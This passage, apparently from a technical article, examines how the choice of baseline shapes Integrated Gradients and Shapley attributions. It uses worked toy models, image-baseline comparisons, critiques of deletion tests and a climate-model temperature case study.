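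Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use linear models to argue that attribution itself requires a baseline, regardless of the network. In a linear model, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which can't be calculated without choosing a baseline x′. The simpler formula wᵢxᵢ is the same expression with a baseline of zero.

In a nonlinear network, the baseline also determines where the straight line starts, and therefore which gradients enter the average.

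### Blame and absence

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Their 2017 paper represents the absence of the cause with a single baseline input and claims that most deep networks have a natural baseline, where the prediction is neutral. For object recognition, this is the black image.

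A network needs a number for every feature, so some number has to stand for a feature's absence, and often no number does so convincingly. In a blood test, for example, a glucose level of zero is a reading that no living patient has, rather than a missing value. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) address this problem by looking for medically meaningful baselines for medical data.

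The absence of something can also be informative. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that if features record presence or absence as 1 or 0, a baseline of zeros gives no attribution to any feature whose value is 0. For example, a loan applicant who has never missed a payment has a 0 in the missed-payments column. That 0 may be the main reason for a low predicted risk, but its attribution will be zero.

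### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who recommend a neutral baseline can mean at least four different things:

- **Near-zero score:** the network's output at the baseline is close to 0.
- **Absence of signal:** the baseline contains nothing for the network to recognise.
- **Average input:** every feature has its mean value over the data.
- **Uninformed prediction:** the output at the baseline equals the best prediction one could make without knowing anything about the case.

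Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score so that a reader can treat the attributions as shares of the prediction without thinking about the baseline.

A near-zero score is not enough to make a baseline neutral. An ordinary photograph of a microscope, for example, normally scores close to zero for "elephant", and tiny, carefully designed changes can make the score exactly zero. If either version is the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ contain the outline of the microscope, and the attributions can show traces of it. This is why the 2017 paper also requires a complete absence of signal in the baseline.

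In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed a completely black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them, and the network still produced boxes and class scores. They therefore reject the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero. In their view, the user should choose the baseline by looking at the input alone and accept whatever output it produces as the reference. They think the rule seemed to work in 2017 because softmax pushes the scores of unlikely classes towards zero, which doesn't happen to box coordinates.

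Cui and Fan are right that completeness holds for any baseline. A near-zero score at the baseline only makes the total easier to read. Their case for black as the default baseline is weaker. They argue that people and networks both understand a picture through pixel values with an implicit reference of 0. But many image networks receive pictures only after software has subtracted the average colour, so for them an input of zeros is a uniform, greyish picture.

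A near-zero score can also differ from an uninformed prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the picture should give each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001, which is close to zero. With two equally common classes, healthy and ill, the uninformed probability is 0.5, and a score near zero for "ill" means near-certainty that the patient is healthy. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the 2017 paper's advice as calling for equal probabilities for all classes, which are near zero only if there are many classes.

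Mamalakis and colleagues say that scientists typically find the average input a very informative baseline, because it highlights the features whose departure from the average affected the prediction. A linear model's output at the average input equals its average output, but for a nonlinear model the two usually differ. For example, let f(x) = x², and let x be −1 or 1 equally often. The average input is 0, and f(0) = 0. But the model outputs 1 in every case, so 1 is both the average prediction and the best prediction without knowing x.

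The average input is 0, a value that x never takes. Using it as the baseline gives x an attribution of 1 at x = 1. But relative to the uninformed prediction there is nothing to explain, because learning x never changes the output.

### Classification and regression

Most of the early work on attribution dealt with classification, where the output has a more natural zero. A two-class network usually computes a raw score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) takes the decision boundary, where the score is 0, as the natural reference. For a linear classifier, it picks a point x̃ on the boundary and rewrites the score as the sum of the terms wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). This removes the score's constant term b, so the features account for the whole score.

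Regression predicts a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, and has no such boundary. The meaning of a zero output often depends on the units. If a model forecasts temperature, a baseline with an output near zero would be a freezing day in Celsius but close to absolute zero in kelvin.

Even where zero has a clear meaning, it may be a poor comparison. Letzgus and colleagues warn that uninteresting, coarse effects can then dominate the explanation. In one of their examples, a network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Explaining an estimate of 40 relative to 0 would mostly show why the face is not a newborn's, while explaining it relative to 35 would show what makes the person look slightly older than 35. They therefore say that the user of a regression model has to choose the reference value. Mamalakis and colleagues similarly say that the user's baseline provides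 the "as opposed to" in regression, as the classes do in classification.

Putting the baseline on the decision boundary fixes its output but doesn't determine which input to use, so Mamalakis and colleagues go too far in concluding that a single uninformative baseline should suffice for classification. For example, the classifier F = x₁ + x₂ − 4 has a score of 2 at the input (3, 3). The points (2, 2) and (4, 0) are both on the boundary, where F = 0, but the baseline (2, 2) gives attributions of (1, 1), while (4, 0) gives (−1, 3).

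With more than two classes, the meaning of a raw score of 0 is less clear. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 0 for one class has meaning only relative to the other scores.

### Many inputs share the neutral output

In a nonlinear model, baselines with the same output can give even more varied attributions. For F = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), a baseline (a, b) gives attributions of (2 − a)(3 + b)/2 for x₁ and (3 − b)(2 + a)/2 for x₂.

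| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 8 | −2 |

The output is exactly 0 at all three baselines, and each set of attributions adds up to 6. With the baseline (0, 5), x₂ gets a negative attribution because it falls from 5 to 3, which lowers the product. All three sets are correct Integrated Gradients attributions for their baselines.

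Requiring a baseline to score near zero fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided between the inputs. Every baseline (0, b) has an output of 0 and gives 3 + b to x₁ and 3 − b to x₂. Someone could therefore choose any division of the 6 and then find a zero-scoring baseline that produces it.

Hentschel (2026) argues in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that a neutral output typically corresponds to many inputs. If f₀ is the neutral output, the neutral inputs are all the points where F(x) = f₀. With two features, these points typically form a curve, and with n features, a surface of n − 1 dimensions. In the product example, with f₀ = 0, they are the two coordinate axes. Choosing among the neutral inputs therefore requires a criterion other than the output.

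One possible baseline is the neutral input closest to x, and Letzgus and colleagues mention a nearby point with zero output as a possible reference. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the nearest such point is (0, 3), and using it as the baseline attributes all 6 to x₁. But if x₁ is a length and we halve its unit, the input becomes (4, 3), the nearest point becomes (4, 0), and x₂ gets all 6. Integrated Gradients itself satisfies affine scale invariance, but choosing the baseline by distance makes the attributions depend on the units.

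Izzo and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that infinitely many inputs share a neutral output, and proposed a way to select one. Their neutral value is the output at which the user's decision changes, such as 0.2 for a lender who refuses applicants with a default risk above 0.2. The search starts with every feature at the value that lowers the output most, then moves all the features together through the percentiles of the data until the output reaches the neutral value. If debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it, the search might stop with debt at its 30th percentile and income at its 70th. This works for a network with a single layer and smoothly rising activation functions. For deeper networks, the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

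Izzo and colleagues tested their baseline with Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card clients, and compared it with four others, including zero and the average input. As they replaced features with baseline values, only their baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. Their setup nearly guaranteed this result, because they measured confidence as distance from a probability of 0.5 and had set the neutral value to 0.5. In another test, they retrained the model without the features that each attribution ranked highest and measured the loss in performance. Their baseline did best on the credit card data, but averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did better on the synthetic data.

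### Hentschel's solution

Hentschel objects that a constructed neutral point may lie far from any real case. In his two-feature example, such a point has the right output but lies in a corner of the data with few cases, while the average input lies in the middle of the data but has the wrong output. He proposes using many baselines, all real cases for which the model's output is already neutral.

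For regression, he sets f₀ to the average of the model's predictions over the data and selects a fixed number of observed cases whose predictions are closest to f₀. If their average prediction is a little too high or too low, he shifts the selection until that average is as close to f₀ as possible. The Shapley value is then an average over the selected cases.

When there are several classes, he subtracts their mean raw score from each class's raw score, which removes the arbitrary constant, and uses the same set of neutral cases for every class. Each feature's attributions then add up to zero across the classes, so a feature that counts in favour of one class counts against one or more others.

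Hentschel reports that a companion proposal for Integrated Gradients uses the same principle. The most direct way to apply it is to compute one attribution from each neutral case and average them. By completeness, the averages add up to F(x) minus the mean output of the selected cases, which is about F(x) − f₀. In the x² example, both −1 and 1 are neutral, and the attribution at x = 1 is 0 from either baseline, which is correct relative to the uninformed prediction.

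The proposal ensures that the baselines are inputs that can occur and that the attributions add up to the difference the user wants to explain. It is also reproducible, since it involves no random sampling. But how it divides the difference among the features depends on the dataset of neutral cases. Suppose the neutral output is 0 and the neutral cases are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5), all equally common. The average attribution of the product at (2, 3) is then about 4.17 for x₁ and 1.83 for x₂. If half of the neutral cases are (0, 5) and the rest are divided equally between the other two, the same model and input give 5.125 and 0.875. A hospital that imported a diagnostic model and selected neutral cases from its own patients could get different explanations than the hospital that built it.

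That is acceptable if the user wants to compare the input with typical neutral cases in a given population. But averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. The attribution of x₂ ranges from −2 to 4.5 across the three, so the user should see the spread as well as the average.

With some models, there are few neutral cases to select. If a classifier gives almost everyone a probability near 0 or 1, the average may be 0.5 even though few predictions are close to it. When this happens, Hentschel accepts a wider selection and recommends reporting the number of cases in it and their average prediction.

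Completeness gives no reason to prefer neutral cases to the whole dataset, because both have the same average prediction, f₀. Hentschel prefers neutral cases because each one's prediction is close to f₀, whereas the whole dataset mixes predictions far above f₀ with predictions far below it. But he says the user's question should determine the reference, and his method also accepts a decision threshold as f₀. His position is therefore closer to that of Mamalakis and colleagues than the word "canonical" suggests. They regard the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage, because different baselines can answer different scientific questions.

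Realistic baselines also don't guarantee realistic intermediate inputs. In the x² example, −1 and 1 are both real and neutral, but the straight line between them consists of values that x never takes. Hentschel acknowledges a similar limit for the Shapley value, which mixes features from the input with features from a neutral case and can produce combinations that never occur.

### Unstated baselines

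Some attribution methods use a baseline even though the user doesn't choose one. Input×Gradient compares the input with zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, derive this from the first-order approximation F(x) − F(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ. The terms on the right are the Input×Gradient attributions, so they add up to an estimate of the difference between the outputs at x and at zero. Cui and Fan reach the same conclusion from the sum that approximates Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of zero and a single step, the sum uses only the gradient at the input and becomes Input×Gradient.

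The meaning of zero depends on the scale used for the data. In the drinks model, Input×Gradient attributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 crates to a temperature of 20 °C. If the shop records the same temperature as 68 °F and adjusts the model to match, the weight becomes 0.5/1.8 and the attribution becomes 18.9 crates, because the method now compares the day with one at 0 °F instead of 0 °C.

Neural networks usually receive standardised data, which is produced by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s. The weight becomes 0.5s and the feature becomes (T − 12)/s, so the attribution is 0.5(T − 12), or 4 crates. Standardising has changed the zero baseline from a freezing day to an average one, although the predictions are the same.

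Standardising the inputs can make an all-zero baseline easier to interpret. Higgs and colleagues study the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation model of chaos. In its original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state once it has settled into its usual behaviour. After standardisation, zero is the mean state, though a system may never visit its mean state either.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a zero baseline for a different reason. Its basic rule gives each unit a share of the output in proportion to its activity times its connection weight. A unit with zero activity receives nothing, so zero is the baseline in every layer. In the drinks model, the temperature term and the constant are both 10 at 20 °C, so each receives 10 of the 20 crates.

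For ReLU networks, the basic rule gives much the same result as Input×Gradient. Other rules favour positive contributions or pass on only those. Higgs and colleagues point out that the rule then effectively determines the reference, so a user who chooses a rule to get a clearer picture may also be changing what the input is compared with.

A baseline can also be implicit inside the network. Cui and Fan point out this problem in ODAM, which explains object detectors by multiplying gradients by the activity of an intermediate layer. Its implicit baseline is a layer in which every unit is at zero, and there may be no picture that produces such a layer. Cui and Fan instead feed a baseline picture through the network and integrate from the activity it produces in that layer, so the comparison is between two pictures that a person can look at.

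Unstated baselines can make methods appear to disagree when they don't. Mamalakis and colleagues advise using the same baseline for every method in a comparison. For the drinks model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 °C attributes 10 crates to the temperature, and Input×Gradient on standardised data attributes 4. Both methods are exact for a linear model. They differ by 6 crates only because the first compares the day with 0 °C and the second compares it with 12 °C.

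## How does the baseline change the attributions of an image?

In a model with one feature, like the drinks model, a new baseline only changes the size of one attribution. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so a new baseline can move attribution from one part of the picture to another.

The most visible effect comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for every black pixel when the baseline is black. These pixels get no attribution, even if the network uses them to recognise the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. The Inception V4 network labels the picture correctly with high confidence, but the attributions leave out the black parts of the whale.

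A toy model shows how much the baseline can change the attributions. Its output is F = w − b, where w is the brightness of a pixel in the whale's white patch and b is the brightness of a pixel on its black back. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the input (w, b) is (1, 0) and the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of the white pixel | Attribution of the black pixel |
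|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (½, ½) | 0 | ½ | ½ |

All three baselines are uniform images for which the model outputs exactly 0, so each meets the 2017 paper's requirements for a neutral baseline. The model responds equally strongly to both pixels, but Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to one pixel with a black baseline and to the other with a white baseline.

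Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less attribution. With a black baseline, a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 gets a tenth of the attribution of a white one if their average gradients are the same. In a colour picture, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value is a separate feature. A pure red pixel has no green or blue, so with a black baseline only its red value can receive attribution.

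A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, which is reasonable where black stands for absence, as in the empty background behind a white digit. It is less reasonable for the black back of a whale, which is part of the whale. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper acknowledged this effect and that it follows from what a baseline is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the all-zero baseline often pathological and notes that black pixels are features too.

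The black image is still the usual choice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both use it in their main experiments and describe it as standard practice.

### Alternatives to a single colour

With a single-colour baseline, integrated gradients gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues looked at four alternatives. Each replaces the input's pixels in a different way, which changes what it means for a pixel to be "missing".

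The maximum-distance baseline sets every value to the farther end of the brightness range, so dark pixels become white and bright pixels become black. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so no pixel gets zero merely because of its colour. In the toy model, the baseline is (0, 1) and both pixels get an attribution of 1.

But this baseline represents a missing pixel by its opposite. The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph in which the whale's outline is still visible, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains too much information about the input to represent absence. It can also give similar pixels very different baseline values. A brightness of 0.49 has a baseline value of 1 and a brightness of 0.51 has a value of 0, so two nearly identical neighbours with the same average gradient get attributions of opposite sign.

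A blurred copy of the input is closer to what people mean by missing information. Each pixel of the baseline is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours, so the baseline lacks fine detail. This biases the attributions towards edges and texture. In the middle of a large, even area, the blurred picture is almost the same as the original, so the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero. The black flank of the whale would still get almost no attribution, and so would a white flank. The width of the blur matters too, because a narrow blur leaves large shapes recognisable.

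A uniform noise baseline draws every pixel value at random from the whole brightness range, so it treats a missing pixel as one that could have had any value. This baseline favours no colour in advance, but in any single draw some of its pixels are close in value to the corresponding input pixels, which then get little attribution. This makes the attribution map speckled, and the speckles change with every draw.

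The Gaussian baseline adds Gaussian noise to the input itself, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. A "missing" pixel is then one whose value is slightly uncertain, or very uncertain if σ is large. Sturmfels and colleagues keep the values within the valid range, so the baseline approaches uniform noise as σ grows. Like uniform noise, it treats neighbouring pixels as independent, although in real photographs they usually resemble each other.

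When σ is small, the noise in the Gaussian baseline is positive as often as negative, so the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ average to zero. For a linear model, every attribution therefore tends to zero as one averages over more draws, except at pixels near the ends of the brightness range. For a smooth nonlinear model, the average attribution of feature i is approximately −(σ²/2) × ∂²F/∂xᵢ². This measures how sharply the output curves around the input, and reveals little about how the network got from a blank image to its prediction.

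Sturmfels and colleagues connect the Gaussian baseline with SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. One version of SmoothGrad also multiplies each gradient by the noisy image. The Gaussian baseline multiplies it only by the noise, and it evaluates gradients all along the line between the image and its noisy copy instead of only at the noisy copy. They suggest that SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because independent noise prevents the network from relying on one pixel out of a group of similar ones.

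### Testing baselines by removing pixels

Sturmfels and colleagues warn against choosing among these baselines by how well their maps outline the object. They altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by setting the brightness of each image's top left corner according to the digit it showed, and trained a network that scored above 99%. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A plain edge detector, which does not use the network, still produced a convincing outline of the digit. An attribution with baselines from the training data correctly highlighted the corner, even though that result looks wrong.

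They therefore compared the baselines numerically. For 1,000 test photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly, they ranked the pixels by attribution under each baseline, removed the highest-ranked ones, and recorded how far the score for the true class fell. A faster fall counts in favour of the baseline. They removed pixels by replacing them with either the mean value or their blurred counterparts, and included a random ranking as a control.

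A second test removed a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map. This should be more informative than removing single pixels, because much about a single missing pixel can be inferred from its neighbours.

In the first test, uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training data did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. In the box test, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs. Each method used 500 samples, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a random one to converge, and the paper describes its settings for blur and noise as somewhat arbitrary. It concludes that no baseline was clearly the best.

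The blurred baseline's result points to a circularity in testing attributions by removing pixels. A removed pixel must be replaced with something, and choosing the replacement means choosing a baseline again. In the toy model, the test confirms the attributions from whichever baseline supplies the replacement. Replacing the white pixel with black lowers the output from 1 to 0, while replacing the black pixel with black changes nothing, which confirms the attributions (1, 0) from the black baseline. If the replacement is white, removing the white pixel changes nothing and removing the black pixel lowers the output to 0, which confirms the attributions (0, 1) from the white baseline.

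*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that how a deletion test removes pixels can determine which families of attribution methods score best, even for linear models. The test removes pixels in order of importance. If it replaces them with zero, pixel i changes the output of a linear model by wᵢxᵢ, and the optimal methods include Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. If it adds uniform noise to them instead, the size of the change depends only on wᵢ, and the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

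They found the same instability in practice when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a common image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on which of 11 replacements they used. The reverse procedure, insertion, starts from a picture made entirely of the replacement and puts the most important pixels back first. Its rankings were much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data, so methods score well mostly by quickly making the picture look normal again.

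None of the 11 replacements both removed information well and kept the image realistic. The network confidently predicted classes for most of the replacement images on their own, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. Picard and colleagues built a better replacement for each network by searching for an image that brings the activity of its second-to-last layer to zero. These images vary greatly between networks, and the search may not find the best one. But the method at least judges whether an image is empty by the network's activity rather than by how the image looks to a person.

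Sturmfels and colleagues raise a related objection to all such tests, including their own. The score may fall after a pixel is removed because the pixel was informative, or because the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining the network on altered pictures addresses this, but the test then examines a different network. Cui and Fan reject removal tests and prefer to measure the error between an attribution and the quantity it should explain. If that quantity is F(x) − F(x′), every baseline passes because of completeness, so the criterion can't help choose between baselines.

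### Newer comparisons

A later comparison on tabular data, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), also found no baseline that was best everywhere. It reported that the choice of baseline can dramatically affect the quality of attributions.

More recently, Kim and colleagues compared the straight-line path with two others, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50. They scored each path by its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. The guided path first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients, and the spectral path, their own proposal, adds the coarse structure of the picture before its details.

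| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The ranking of baselines depends on the integration path. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the black image does worst by a wide margin, and using a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the score. The mean colour is best for the guided path, and black is best for the spectral path.

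In the table, the guided path scores higher than the straight line when both use a black baseline, 0.254 to 0.156. But the straight line scores 0.304 with a blurred baseline, which is higher than the guided path with black. Researchers who report that a new path improves on Integrated Gradients should therefore check that the improvement remains when Integrated Gradients uses a better baseline. The scores come from removal tests, so the choice of replacement may have influenced them. They are good evidence that the baseline matters a great deal for the straight line, but weaker evidence that blurring is the right choice.

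### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is satisfactory, one can use many and average the results. This removes the speckles that a single random baseline causes, because a pixel that happens to match one baseline will differ from most of the others. Erion and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Expected Gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues describe in detail. The user chooses a reference distribution D, such as uniform noise or the training data, and the attribution is

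EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here E means the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The inner expression is the Integrated Gradients formula before integration, so Expected Gradients averages the Integrated Gradients attributions over all baselines in D.

Instead of following each line from end to end, the software draws a baseline and a value of α, computes one gradient, and repeats this k times. With k = 500, it evaluates one point on each of 500 lines, which takes as many gradients as 500 steps along a single line. This converges more slowly, because the error of a random average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k instead of 1/k. Sturmfels and colleagues saw this in their plots, where the total of the attributions took longer to settle.

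By completeness, the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over D. If D is the training data, they explain why this prediction differs from the average prediction. Sturmfels and colleagues give a good reason for using the training data. Machine learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so that distribution can describe what values a pixel might have had if its value were unknown.

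Averaging doesn't remove the choice, however, because someone still has to decide which photographs go into D. For a linear model, Expected Gradients reduces to wᵢ × (xᵢ − the mean of x′ᵢ), which is ordinary Integrated Gradients with the mean of D as its baseline. In the toy whale model, if D consists of photographs taken at night, with an average brightness of 0.1, the white pixel gets an attribution of 0.9 and the black pixel 0.1. If D consists of snow scenes with an average brightness of 0.9, the two attributions swap. Sturmfels and colleagues themselves ask whether using a distribution only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline.

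The same formula shows that averaging only partly fixes the blindness to colour. When D is uniform noise, its mean is mid-grey, so a linear model gives mid-grey pixels an attribution of zero. Averaging helps only where the network's response is nonlinear. For example, if F = (x − ½)² and x = ½, a grey baseline gives an attribution of 0, but black and white baselines each give −¼, so their average is also −¼.

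Even with a fixed dataset, the user has to decide whether to compare the whale with all the photographs or only with those of other killer whales. In their review of baseline methods in *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) note that physicists have made the comparison explicit by averaging over background events.

### Building a set of baselines from the input

In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) construct a set of baselines that imitates the calculation of the Shapley value. Like Izzo and colleagues, they object that several inputs can share a score of zero.

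Shapley Integrated Gradients divides the image into patches. It makes each baseline by keeping a random set of patches from the input and filling the rest with a default value. It then computes Integrated Gradients from each baseline to the full image and averages the results. Patches kept in a baseline get zero attribution from it because they already equal the input. The user still has to choose the default value, so the method depends on an ordinary baseline.

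The theory requires every number of kept patches to be equally likely, because the Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. The paper's proof assumes equal probabilities, but its printed algorithm makes some numbers more likely than others. With nine patches, 84% of the algorithm's baselines would keep either none or eight.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in GridWorld, a maze small enough for them to calculate exact Shapley values for 12 and for 20 players. Over ten runs in each of four settings, the method ranked the players closer to their exact order than a random, zero or mean baseline did. It took 55 seconds in the smaller maze, compared with 4.6 seconds for each of the others. On ImageNet, where a graphics processor can handle many baselines at once, it took about as long as a zero or mean baseline.

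The results on photographs were less favourable. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed from 500 ImageNet pictures, ResNet kept its original prediction almost as often with the paper's method as with the zero and mean baselines. Samples of 1,000 and 1,500 pictures gave the same result. The paper still concludes that the method improves explanations, but for photographs this rests mainly on maps that look better to its authors, such as one that follows the outline of a bird more closely. The GridWorld result is sound, but it supports the method only for someone who already wants Shapley values.

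### Weighting baselines

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object to averaging attributions equally across baselines, because some baselines suit a given image badly. Their method draws 5 to 10 baselines and computes an attribution from each. It then masks the highest-ranked pixels of each attribution until the network's score falls to half its original value. Baselines that need fewer pixels masked get more weight in the final average.

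They compared the method with Expected Gradients on six image networks. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell by 24% to 35%, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. They also measured how well the highest-ranked pixels overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the object. On ResNet50, this score rose from 0.390 to 0.447, and across the six networks the gains were between about 7% and 17%. (The paper reports a gain of 15% for one network, VGG19, but its scores of 0.427 and 0.457 amount to 7%.)

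The deletion result is less impressive than it looks, because the method selects baselines by masking pixels and the test then scores them the same way. Masking a pixel means filling it with a value the paper calls neutral, so the method relies on one assumed baseline to select another. The overlap result avoids this circularity, but it rests on the assumption that the network relies on the object rather than on something else in the picture, as in the altered MNIST images.

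The paper also suggests discarding the worst baselines, which it says cuts computation by 40% to 50%. On ResNet50, the reported deletion score barely changes, from 0.02879 to 0.02870. The saving is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which must compute a baseline's attributions before it can discard that baseline. The proof that weighting makes attributions more stable also has a gap, because it assumes that the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of the attributions, which the masking procedure doesn't guarantee.

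Weighting also changes the sum of the attributions, which becomes F(x) minus a weighted average of the baseline outputs. The weights differ from image to image, so two photographs of the same whale may have different averages, and a reader can't directly compare their attributions. Because the weights also depend on the network, the method is no longer linear, and the attributions for an average of two networks may not equal the average of their attributions.

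Martino and Tschiatschek choose a baseline prediction instead of a baseline image. Their baseline gives every class the same probability, and they change the input step by step to bring the model's prediction closer to it. They acknowledge that other baseline predictions are possible. A user could choose a prediction that favours one other class, or a tie between two classes.

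## What question does each baseline ask of a physical prediction?

A climate scientist can compare this year's temperature map with last year's or with a nineteenth-century average, and both comparisons are meaningful independently of the network. Mamalakis and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to explain a single prediction four times, changing only the baseline.

### The data and the network

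The temperatures come from a climate model called CESM2, so every year in the study is simulated. The study uses 80 runs of the model, each covering 1850 to 2100, with emissions after 2014 taken from a scenario called SSP3-7.0. All the runs have the same external influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but different natural fluctuations. The best known of these fluctuations is El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years and occurs in different years in different runs.

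The network receives a 10,512-pixel map of one year's average air temperatures from a single run. It has to predict that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. Averaging cancels most of the natural fluctuations, so the target is the forced temperature, the part caused by the external influences. To predict it well, the network must ignore any El Niño on the map.

The network is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was about 0.068 °C. They then chose the 2022 map from the 80th run, for which the network's prediction of 15.4 °C was almost exactly right. They explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP because both methods let the user choose the baseline and satisfy completeness.

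| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

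### Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C?

The all-zero map has a temperature of 0 °C at every point on Earth, and no map in the training or test data looked like that. Mamalakis and colleagues include it because it is very common and the default in many attribution methods. With this baseline, most attributions are positive and most of them fall between 55°S and 55°N. They conclude that the network has learned the basic fact that the globe can't be at 0 °C because the tropics and subtropics store heat from the sun and the greenhouse effect.

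A simpler explanation is that the highlighted zone reflects temperature itself. Each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which here is the local temperature in Celsius, so places well above freezing get a large factor and places near freezing get a factor near zero, whatever the network has learned about them. Yearly averages drop to around 0 °C near 55° to 60° of latitude, about where the highlighted zone ends. Parts of Antarctica probably appear because they are so far below zero.

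The same factor probably explains why the Himalayas stand out with the 1850–1880 baseline but not with the zero baseline. An invented linear model with two pixels shows how this can happen. The tropical pixel has a weight of 0.01 and a temperature of 27 °C in 2022, up from 26 °C in the nineteenth century. The mountain pixel has a weight of 0.05 and a temperature of 0 °C, up from −2 °C.

| Baseline | Attribution of the tropical pixel | Attribution of the mountain pixel |
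|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0 kelvin everywhere | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| Nineteenth-century mean | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The mountain pixel has five times the weight of the tropical one, but it gets zero attribution with the Celsius baseline because its temperature happens to be 0°C, the melting point of ice. If the data had been in kelvin, an all-zeros baseline would have meant absolute zero, and the mountain pixel would have dominated the attributions. The nineteenth-century baseline gives the same attributions in either unit.

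### Why warmer than 1850–1880, and why cooler than 2025?

With the mean of 1850–1880 as baseline, the attributions divide up 1.3 °C of warming. They are mostly positive and fall on land and ocean in the middle latitudes. The high latitudes receive almost no attribution, although they warmed a great deal. This result is more informative than the zero-baseline map because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large at high latitudes. An attribution near zero there means the average gradient is also near zero, so the network makes little use of those pixels.

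Mamalakis and colleagues hypothesize that this is because temperatures near the poles fluctuate a lot from year to year, which makes them unreliable evidence of forced warming. The grid may also contribute. On a latitude-longitude grid, a pixel at 75° covers about a quarter of the area of one at the equator, so even a plain average over the Earth's surface would give it about a quarter of the weight.

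The 2070–2100 baseline highlights nearly the same regions with the opposite sign. One would expect this from a nearly linear network, because the places that warmed before 2022 keep warming afterward.

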